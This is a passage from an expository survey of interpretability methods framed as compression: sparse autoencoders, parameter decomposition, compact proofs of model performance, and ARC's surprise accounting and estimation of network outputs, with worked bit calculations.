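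When the passage contradicted the model's memory, feature ablation typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty about which one the model used, MechLight removed 16.5%, and the other two methods removed about 9%. If both sources were equally common, there would be 1 bit of uncertainty per answer, and feature ablation would leave 0.8 bits. When two passages contradicted each other and the probe had to predict which one the model used, MechLight removed 24.9% and feature ablation 17.9%. These percentages come from the mutual information, and the code lengths followed a similar pattern.

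Integrated gradients and attention had scored well on standard tests of faithfulness, which remove the highlighted words or keep only those words and measure how the model's answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness and usefulness to a reader as separate qualities, and these results support the distinction. Highlighted words can affect the answer without showing whether it came from the passage or from memory. All four methods were also biased by position when there were two long passages. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the second passage, while the attention method and MechLight tended to favour the first, even when the model had used the other one.

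The probe is only a rough substitute for a human reader. It receives five numbers without the words they belong to, so it can't use the fact that "Ankara" is highlighted, but it can detect small numerical differences that a person would miss. MechLight's score needs another control because the method uses the model's answer to choose an attention head, and different heads may produce different ranges of scores. The probe might therefore identify the kind of head, and through it the source of the answer, without relying on which words are highlighted. Giving a second probe only the identity of the chosen head would show how much of the 16.5% could come from that choice.

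## Can a network's activations and weights be described in few bits?

A probe can find only properties that a researcher thought to label, but sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition need no labels. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activations into parts, while parameter decomposition breaks up the weights. Both search for a description in which only a few parts matter for any one input. Researchers have justified both methods by the principle that the shortest faithful description is best. How many bits do these descriptions take, and what exactly do they describe?

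### Activations as a message

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a layer's activations, say 768 numbers, into a list of perhaps 25,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, and the number there is how strongly the feature is active. The decoder stores a direction (a vector of 768 numbers) for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds the results to approximate the activations. Training reduces both the error in this approximation and the number of active features, in the hope that people can understand a few features at a time.

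Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else, to within a set error. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the active features for every token. If L₀ features out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, one token takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits,

because the message has to identify each active feature as well as give its strength. They work this out for GPT-2, with 7 bits per strength:

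| Code | Active numbers | Bits to identify each | Total bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | 0 | 5,376 |
| Autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 14.6 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 1,999 | 2,006 |

(The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies 1,999 by 7, but its formula adds them.) The last code is the sparsest possible, with a single active feature, but it takes more bits than the ordinary autoencoder. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because its copy captures only 93% of the variance and the other two codes are exact.

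The same trade-off applies to smaller changes. Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 features adds one bit to the name of every active feature. The message gets shorter only if the larger dictionary reduces the number of active features from 65 to 62 or fewer.

These totals leave out the decoder, because its length doesn't grow with the number of tokens. At 8 bits per number, the decoder for 25,000 features takes 154 million bits, and the shorter messages save that many bits after about 39,000 tokens. But if the dictionary grows with the data, the decoder has to be counted, because otherwise memorisation would look like compression. For example, a dictionary could store every activation vector from a sample of a billion tokens. Each message would then be a 30-bit serial number, far shorter than 1,405 bits, but the decoder would contain all the original activations and take at least 5,376 bits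 per token.

### Features that can be understood one at a time

A more complicated decoder might compress the activations further and leave something as unreadable as a zip file. Ayonrinde and his co-authors therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. The explanation of several active features together should be approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

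For example, someone who understands "big", "blue" and "ball" separately also understands "big blue ball". Without this property, a reader might have to learn how each feature changes the meaning of the others, and 25,000 features form 312 million pairs. The usual decoder has this property at the level of vectors, because it only adds directions together.

That is true of the decoder, but the rest of the network may combine the same features differently. For example, the directions for "praise" and "negation" can add perfectly in the decoder while the next layer responds to the pair in a way that can't be predicted from either feature alone.

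Independent additivity also allows features to form a tree, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Suppose half of all texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary autoencoder might learn the separate features "bird" and "other animal". This takes 1.62 bits per text, with 0.5 features active on average. A tree sends "animal" first and sends "bird or not" only when there is an animal. This takes only 1.5 bits, with 0.75 features active on average, so minimising description length favours the tree even though it has more active features.

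### The experiment on digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for the shortest description by training autoencoders of different widths on MNIST's handwritten digits and keeping those with the same reconstruction error, a mean squared error of 0.015. They rounded each feature's strength to about 5 bits, which changed the error by only about 0.0001, then calculated the entropy of each feature's strength and added these entropies to get the length of the message.

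Narrow autoencoders with many active features produced long messages because each message included the strength of every active feature. Their features were points or small fragments of digits. Very wide autoencoders had few active features, but their messages were also long because identifying each active feature took more bits. Their features looked like whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder between these extremes produced the shortest messages, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

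Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, so the result supports the idea that minimizing description length can find readable parts. But the evidence is thin. The researchers judged the features by eye, and the autoencoders described pictures, not the activations of a network. The paper's only figures for a language model come from the GPT-2 calculation, which compares one existing autoencoder with two extremes and doesn't search for the shortest description. Such a search would take a lot of computation, because it requires training a series of autoencoders.

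### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge the dictionary of features that an autoencoder learns from a language model, broad features tend to split into narrower ones. Some of this feature splitting reveals real distinctions, but the autoencoder may also learn dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Measuring sparsity by the number of active features encourages this splitting.

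Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each property and activate both when the properties occur together, or it can learn separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both", which are never active at the same time. The reconstruction is equally good either way.

| How often A and B occur together | Features learned | Average number active | Bits per input |
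|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | 3 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

With three features, the average number active is always lower, but the description is shorter only when A and B occur together often enough. This gives researchers a definite rule for when to accept a split. However, the rule depends only on how often things occur, so a frequent combination gets its own feature even if the network never uses it as a unit.

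### Weights as a sum of parts

Activations are the results of a computation, so a short list of them may not show how the network computes each layer from the previous one. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead try to split the trained weights into components that add up to the original weights and each implement one mechanism. A mechanism might be the stored fact that the sky is blue, even if the weights that store it are spread over several layers.

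For any given input, the sender lists the components that the network needs. With C components in total, the length is

L(x) = sum over the needed components of (log₂ C + α × rank).

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to, so a rank-one matrix reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. In this derivation, α is the number of bits used to describe each rank-one part's influence on the output. If the network always needs two rank-one parts together, listing them separately takes 2 log₂ C + 2α bits, and treating them as one component saves log₂ C bits. A very large α keeps every component at rank one, while α = 0 merges all the components back into the original network.

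In their most developed form, these methods impose four requirements:

- The components add up to the trained weights. In a two-part code, this limits the corrections that turn the explanation into the target. The methods measure the mismatch as a squared difference between weights, not in bits.
- Each input needs few components, which keeps down the number of log₂ C terms.
- Removing any combination of the other components, wholly or partly, leaves the output the same. This has no term of its own in the formula, but it is what entitles the sender to leave those components out of the message.
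- Each component is simple, which keeps the α × rank term small.

The requirement about combinations rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. For each training input, someone could invent a component that produces the right output but has nothing to do with how the network works, then add one last component to make the total equal the trained weights. Each input would need only one component. But switching some of the supposedly irrelevant components back on would change the output, so the decomposition would fail the test.

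### Three methods

No one can test every combination of components, and the three methods differ mainly in what they do instead. Braun and colleagues use gradients to estimate each component's influence, keep only the most influential components, and train those to reproduce the network's output. They tested this on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The method found all five mechanisms and got their directions almost exactly right (cosine similarity 0.998), but their weights were about 11% too small. Another network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function.

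Each component in this method is as large as the whole network, so memory use quickly becomes prohibitive. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead use rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. A small trained function predicts each piece's importance for a given input as a number g from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be scaled to anything from zero to full strength. A penalty on g favors treating as many pieces as possible as unnecessary. This version recovered the known mechanisms without shrinking them, including in networks where the gradient-based method had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a small transformer and recovered the expected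 two-step circuit for copying repeated patterns.

Random trials can miss the few combinations of removals that do the most damage. So when Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of their four-layer language model in 2026, they added an optimiser that searches for the most harmful combination. They also penalised how often each piece is needed, because a low-rank piece isn't necessarily simple. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms fit into one rank-one piece, each needed on a different 1,000 tokens. Counting the tokens on which each piece is needed gives a total of 2,000 whether or not we separate the mechanisms. The new penalty grows roughly as f log₂ f, where f is the number of tokens on which a piece is needed. Separating the mechanisms therefore lowers the penalty from about 21,900 for the joint piece to about 19,900 in total for the two separate ones.

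This penalty can be justified in terms of bits. A rounding error in a piece does harm every time the network uses that piece, so frequently used pieces require more precision. If the harm grows as the square of the error, a piece used 1,024 times as often requires five more bits per number. However, the researchers say they chose the penalty largely because it worked.

### Grouping the pieces

A mechanism may span several matrices, so the rank-one pieces still have to be grouped. The 2026 work does this by minimising

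sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + α × rank),

where k is the number of groups and s is how often the network needs a group. The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and keeps merging pairs, usually choosing one of the merges that shorten the total most. For two equally common rank-one pieces, merging helps if

α < (c/(1 − c)) × (log₂ k)/2,

where c is the probability that the network needs one piece given that it needs the other. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, pieces merge if c is above about 60%.

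Here α sets how much weight to give to the length of the matrices themselves, rather than measuring the precision of an influence. It can't be their literal length, because even a small piece contains 1,536 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 8 bits each, and pieces would then merge only if c exceeded 99.9%. If the receiver already had all the matrices, α would be 0 and everything would merge. Useful groupings need a value between these extremes, which the researcher has to choose. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found the individual pieces fairly easy to interpret.

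### Results on a language model

The researchers decomposed 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the language model's 67 million parameters. One of the resulting pieces, in the second layer, matters mainly on the word "it", and another matters mainly on verbs such as "is". Together they help the model detect phrases like "it is". Many such pieces span several attention heads, so describing one head at a time would split them up.

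An average token needs 205 pieces, which take about 2,700 bits to identify and contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, a small fraction of the original 28 million. Someone explaining a single token therefore has to examine much less of the network. But the 9,972 pieces in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers altogether, so the full set isn't clearly shorter than the matrices it replaces.

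#### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) with a wider layer in which few features are active. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in cross-entropy. For the same number of active parts, their pieces increased cross-entropy less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts.

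This comparison wasn't quite fair, because standard transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's output, while the weight pieces are trained to reproduce the model's final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. They also varied whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations already altered by the earlier replacements.

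| Replacement | Increase when tested as trained | Increase when tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Weight pieces | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves the score without making them better descriptions of the original layers. Measuring sparsity and reconstruction error can't reveal this if the test conditions match the training conditions. The weight pieces have some advantage in the mismatched test because they were trained with many kinds of partial removal.

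#### Harmful combinations

The pieces are much less robust when an optimiser searches for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unnecessary ones. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A predictor that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 15.6 bits, so the worst removals leave the model's predictions further from the original's than uniform guessing would be.

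Perfect robustness to removing unused pieces may be too much to ask. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each add a disturbance of size 0.01. With random signs, about half are positive and half negative, and the total is typically about 1 in size. Removing only the negative ones raises it to about 50, although none of the pieces does anything important. The researchers limit this by making the optimiser use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. The amount matters for combining explanations, because if switching on the pieces needed for one text disrupts another, two good short descriptions don't combine into a good description of both.

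#### Splitting and repeatability

Larger transcoder dictionaries had more features in use, whereas the number of weight pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the researchers raised the number available eightfold. (This count uses a stricter threshold than the figure of 9,972.) The requirement about combinations keeps the number stable, because if the method split one mechanism into many narrow copies, switching the unneeded copies back on would make the mechanism's output far too large.

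A second test measured the share of features in a small dictionary that had several close matches in a larger one. It was 57% for one pair of transcoders and 2.7% for the weight pieces. This is weaker evidence, because the pieces generally don't match well between runs. When the decomposition was repeated with different random seeds, the best-matching output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for standard single-layer transcoders. The method seems to find a stable number of pieces, but not the same pieces each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case no single one is the shortest description.

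### A short description of what?

Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of a network's activations, while parameter decomposition shortens the description of the weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the second description as a proxy for a description of the whole computation, including how the network's parts interact.

A simple computation can have a short description even when its activations and weights do not. For example, a layer that copies 768 unrelated numbers from its input to its output can be described as "copy". But its activations take thousands of bits, and its weight matrix has rank 768, so the matrix needs 768 rank-one pieces.

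The weights in use can also have a short description even when their effect doesn't. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. If one piece of the weights contributes 3 and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1, whereas the outputs from each piece alone would be 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Two pieces can interact differently at each of a layer's 3,072 neurons, so naming them might take 27 bits while describing their combined effect takes thousands of numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given input, but nobody can calculate the output from such a diagram without running the original model.

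The methods optimise a further approximation, which replaces the count of needed pieces with a smooth penalty, the test of all combinations with a sample of them, and simplicity with rank and frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled general measure of how simple a piece is. Gauderis and colleagues warn that a shorter decomposition can also be harder to put into words.

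Some tests don't measure description length. In one, researchers gave a language model several texts on which a piece of the weights mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they filtered out weak activity, the weight pieces scored about as well as standard transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output. This shows that the texts on which a piece matters have something in common, but not that anyone understands what the piece does with them.

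Editing the network is a more direct test of that. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one piece that matters at the start of emoticons, to make the model complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, although they had deliberately picked an easy case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

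## How surprising is a model's behaviour once it has been explained?

Even a short list of the weights a network uses doesn't show why those weights produce the right answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to detect dangerous behaviour in neural networks, asks how surprising the right answers still are after someone has explained them. Its method, surprise accounting, grew out of attempts to prove that a network is accurate.

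### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers then looked for short proofs of a lower bound on a model's accuracy, measuring a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to carry out.

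The most obvious proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2^47 operations and doesn't show how the model works. Shorter proofs depend on knowing this. Each model has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

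Because attention takes a weighted average of what it copies, the model must be right on an input if it is right on every sequence that contains only the largest number, the last number and one other number from that input. A proof can therefore check combinations of three numbers instead of four. This "cubic" proof takes about four million times fewer operations and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

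Even shorter proofs use only two numbers at a time, so they have to take the worst case of each part of the model separately. Suppose one part adds y to the score of the right answer and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but such a proof has to allow for a loss of 10. Gross and colleagues recover some of this loss by combining the average effect of one part with the other part before taking the worst case.

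| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without combining averages | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column shows how many free numbers it would take to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Across the 102 proof strategies that the researchers tried, shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. The quality of the explanation also affected the bound. Several of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models where this assumption was closer to the truth, although even in the clearest case its accuracy accounted for only 41% of the variation between models.

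Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations. The proof's length measures the explanation's simplicity, and the tightness of its bound measures accuracy. These scores are in different units, so they aren't enough to decide whether a proof 16 times shorter is worth a guarantee 25 points lower.

### Why ARC gave up on proofs

A proof has to allow for the worst combination of small errors, even when the errors normally cancel. In these transformers, the attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product by its largest component with little error. Approximating each matrix separately makes the proof shorter, but the worst combination of the separate errors is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee is worthless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why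 such errors don't build up.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is so hard to prove that something has no structure. One of its examples is that nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although anyone who treats the digits as random will guess a tenth.

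ARC calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation. It is a best guess that treats the parts of a system as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. For example, suppose a neuron that detects curves feeds another that detects larger curves. To prove that the second neuron responds to curves, researchers would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal from the first. In a heuristic explanation, they assume there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

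ARC (2024) tested this approach on a transformer that picks the largest number, estimating the average probability the model gives to the right answer when all the inputs are different. The estimate roughly follows the reasoning of the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. It comes much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs do. However, a best guess comes with no guarantee, and a newly discovered relation can overturn it.

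### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Surprise accounting scores a heuristic explanation with a single total in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the model that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second is the surprisal of the behaviour for someone who knows the explanation. They correspond to proof length and tightness, but we can add them because both are in bits.

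ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves both receive the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine those four results, and one gate combines the remaining two. NOT gates reverse the signal on some of the wires. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

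| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Eight inputs have 2^8 = 256 possible settings. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each setting, so 256 TRUEs in a row have a surprisal of 256 bits.

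An OR gate outputs TRUE unless both of its inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time if the inputs are random. So if we know that the final gate is an OR, each TRUE output has a probability of 3/4 and a surprisal of 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could equally well have been an AND.

The next step compares each wire in the top half with the corresponding wire in the bottom half. There are 15 pairs: eight that carry the original inputs, four after the first layer of gates, two after the next, and one that enters the final OR. In each of the first eight pairs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Checking all 15 pairs takes 15 bits, which brings the surprise of the explanation to 16 bits.

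This pattern makes the two halves tend to give opposite outputs. In the first eight pairs, the two wires always carry opposite signals, so their correlation is −1. When two corresponding gates receive opposite inputs, their outputs are also opposite if one gate is an AND and the other an OR. If both are the same type, their outputs are uncorrelated when we average over the two types. We haven't yet looked at the gate types, so both cases are equally likely and the correlation halves to −0.5. It halves again at each later layer, to −0.25 and then to −0.125 at the final gate. The probability that both inputs to the final OR are FALSE drops from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.219. Each TRUE has a probability of 0.781 and a surprisal of 0.356 bits.

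The 15 extra bits have saved only 15.08 bits, but they make the last step possible. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking these seven pairs takes 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

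The order of discovery matters in a step-by-step search for explanations. If we had noticed the pattern of AND and OR gates before the pattern of NOT gates, the total would have risen to 114.25 bits, because the halves would still have seemed uncorrelated. ARC hoped to find explanations of neural networks by using gradient descent to minimise total surprise. Such a search could miss a good explanation if the first steps towards it don't reduce the total.

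An explanation can also cover untested cases. Suppose we had tried only some of the 256 settings in the example and seen TRUE each time. The OR gate alone would leave 0.415 bits of surprise per test, so the complete explanation would have the lower total after about 53 tests. It would also prove that every untested setting gives TRUE.

#### The difference from MDL

Minimum description length (MDL) gives a different answer for the same circuit. The shortest hypothesis that predicts 256 TRUEs is the constant TRUE, which takes a bit or two to state and leaves none of the outputs unexplained. If the hypothesis must be a circuit, "x₁ OR NOT x₁" is enough. Neither shows why this 15-gate circuit never outputs FALSE. The constant TRUE matches the circuit's outputs but not its intermediate steps. MDL is used to find the best model of some data, whereas surprise accounting is used to explain why a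 particular model behaves as it does.

The two methods also count the bits of an explanation differently. Surprise accounting includes only facts that could have been otherwise. Deductions from those facts add nothing, however long they are, so De Morgan's laws don't increase the 23 bits. An explanation with a low total can therefore still be slow to read or hard to follow.

Checking all 256 outputs one by one moves the 256 bits from the second term to the first and leaves the total unchanged, because each check could have given FALSE. For the same reason, a lookup table is usually a poor explanation of a network, though ARC accepts one for memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

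### When is a model fully understood?

A lower total is better, and to judge how low it can go, ARC compares it with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. In a randomly assembled circuit, the bottom half would match the top half, and an OR gate would join them, only if 23 binary choices came out right: one for each of seven gates, one for each of 15 pairs of wires, and one for the final gate. ARC made those 23 choices deliberately when it built the circuit, so the 23-bit explanation accounts for everything unusual about it, and there's no reason to expect a shorter one.

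ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) uses this comparison as a criterion for understanding trained networks. Someone fully understands a model if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. One way to count those bits is to estimate the share of random weight settings that would perform as well. If one in a thousand would, selecting such a setting takes about ten bits. If the total surprise is greater than the number of bits of optimisation, the explanation relies on coincidences that training didn't have to produce, so there is probably more structure to find.

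AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The three that ARC describes in detail read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest number.

#### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to identify the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC built an ideal version by hand using only weights of +1 and −1. After this version has read both numbers, one neuron contains x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and the other contains x₀ − x₁ if that is positive, so the active neuron identifies the smaller number.

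The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, one input is clearly larger than the other, and it's enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two regions contain the cases where x₀ and x₁ are almost equal, so the network is accurate only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal there too.

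The surprise of the explanation comes from three sets of checks:

- The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size, take 14 bits.
- Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four clear regions takes 4 bits.
- In each of the other two regions, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2^11. A coincidence that close has a surprisal of about 11 bits, which makes 22 for both regions.

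The total is about 40 bits. The calculation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so close to 0 bits of surprise remain. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But nobody has measured the optimisation directly, and the 40 bits are approximate. For instance, swapping the two neurons gives an equally good network with different signs, so the signs should arguably count for one bit less.

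#### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking its regions one at a time would take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries between them to reduce the number of checks. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. Its analysis led to a handmade version that is 99.99% accurate.

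Checking region by region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A network with 16 hidden neurons that reads ten numbers, one per step, has up to 2^160 patterns of active neurons, although most may never occur. If the network has 432 parameters of 32 bits each, its weights contain only 13,824 bits, so at most 13,824 bits of optimisation went into selecting it. An explanation that requires checking far more than 13,824 facts can predict the network perfectly and still not meet ARC's criterion.

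#### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

ARC has only partly explained a network of exactly that size, which is right 95.3% of the time. One neuron approximately contains the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another contains any amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more each contain a maximum that mostly leaves out one earlier number, minus the latest number. Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task because the maximum drops to the second-largest number when the largest is left out, and otherwise stays the same. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 99%.

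But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in the handmade network. Eleven remained largely unexplained, most of them with dense connections to the rest. The errors in the approximations for the other five also grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore couldn't use what it had learned to make a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and it invited others to try.

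One person who took up the challenge online described four neurons, including one that ARC hadn't explained, as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. This fits the neurons' activity with an R² of 0.992 overall, though only about 0.95 on some subsets. Another found that the set of active neurons is quite stable after a large number arrives, so one can treat much of the computation as a chain of linear steps. These are real advances, but they rely partly on observing the network as it runs. Neither person had yet deduced an estimate of the accuracy from the weights, as ARC had asked.

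### Surprising compared with what?

Counting 1 bit for the final OR gate assumes that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and the count for the NOT gates assumes that each wire has an even chance of having one. Together, these assumptions define a reference class, which is a set of possible circuits with a probability for each. A different class gives different totals, much as description length depends on the description language. If there were a third, equally likely type of gate, such as exclusive-or, each gate would take log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits instead of 1, and the complete explanation would have 27.7 bits of surprise instead of 23. The totals also leave out the choice of which gate to mention, although a two-part code would need 3.9 bits to name one of 15.

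We know the right reference class for ARC's circuit because ARC chose the gates of the top half at random, but nobody knows the right class for a trained network. The 432-parameter network usually finds the second-largest number. This is very surprising compared with networks that have random weights, but not at all surprising compared with networks trained on the same task, which would leave nothing to explain. A useful class has to lie between these extremes, and surprise accounting provides no rule for finding it.

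In 2026, ARC still had no complete way to encode a network's structure, or to use that structure once someone had pointed it out, and said it didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case. Its best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression, related to Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. Roughly, an object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is typical. A random string is typical of the set of all strings, so it has low sophistication even though its Kolmogorov complexity is high. In effect, the explanation would specify its own reference class, and the length of that specification would count towards the explanation's total length. This approach is close to MDL, but it describes the network's weights instead of its outputs.

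### Error against compute

ARC now judges explanations mainly by how accurately they predict a model's average behaviour for a given amount of computation. This standard is simpler, doesn't require a reference class, and is closer to ARC's practical aim of estimating the probability of rare catastrophic behaviour. An explanation has to beat random sampling, which runs the model on N random inputs and averages the outputs. The mean squared error of random sampling is the variance of the output divided by N. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 runs estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

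ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example where an explanation could do better than sampling alone. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. With an explanation that shows the conditions are independent, about three million samples are enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe as 10^−18. Without the explanation, one would need about 10^18 samples. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

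ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its weights, that lets one estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it can't rely on the assumption that the network behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. ARC has no formal definition of the term.

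An explanation could satisfy the first version of this principle by stating the average. ARC therefore gives the network an extra input, the context, and requires the same explanation to produce good estimates for randomly chosen contexts, which makes it harder to store the answers. The explanation still only has to be usable by an algorithm, and ARC expects explanations of large networks to be about as large as the networks and possibly as incomprehensible to people.

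The main success so far is with networks that have random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate such a network's average output without running it on any input. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and approximate the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, up to the output. They prove that for networks with fixed depth, n neurons per layer and polynomial activation functions, this takes about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error, provided that error is small enough.

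In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling. It did even better on rare events. Drawing N samples is almost useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/N, but with a similar number of operations, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30%. But it often took longer to run than sampling because the code had not been optimised for the hardware. ARC has since launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates, again for random networks.

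Trained networks are harder to handle than random ones. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks only the simplest departures from it. Training can make specific, more complicated departures important, and an explanation would have to identify which ones to track. One idea is to find a structured distribution of weights from which the trained network looks like a random draw. That distribution would be a reference class made for the network, so using it would raise a new form of the problem that surprise accounting left unsolved. ARC doubts that the idea works exactly as stated.

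In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, separates two assumptions behind this work. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that all computational behaviour has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

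## Could almost any model be made to fit almost any explanation?

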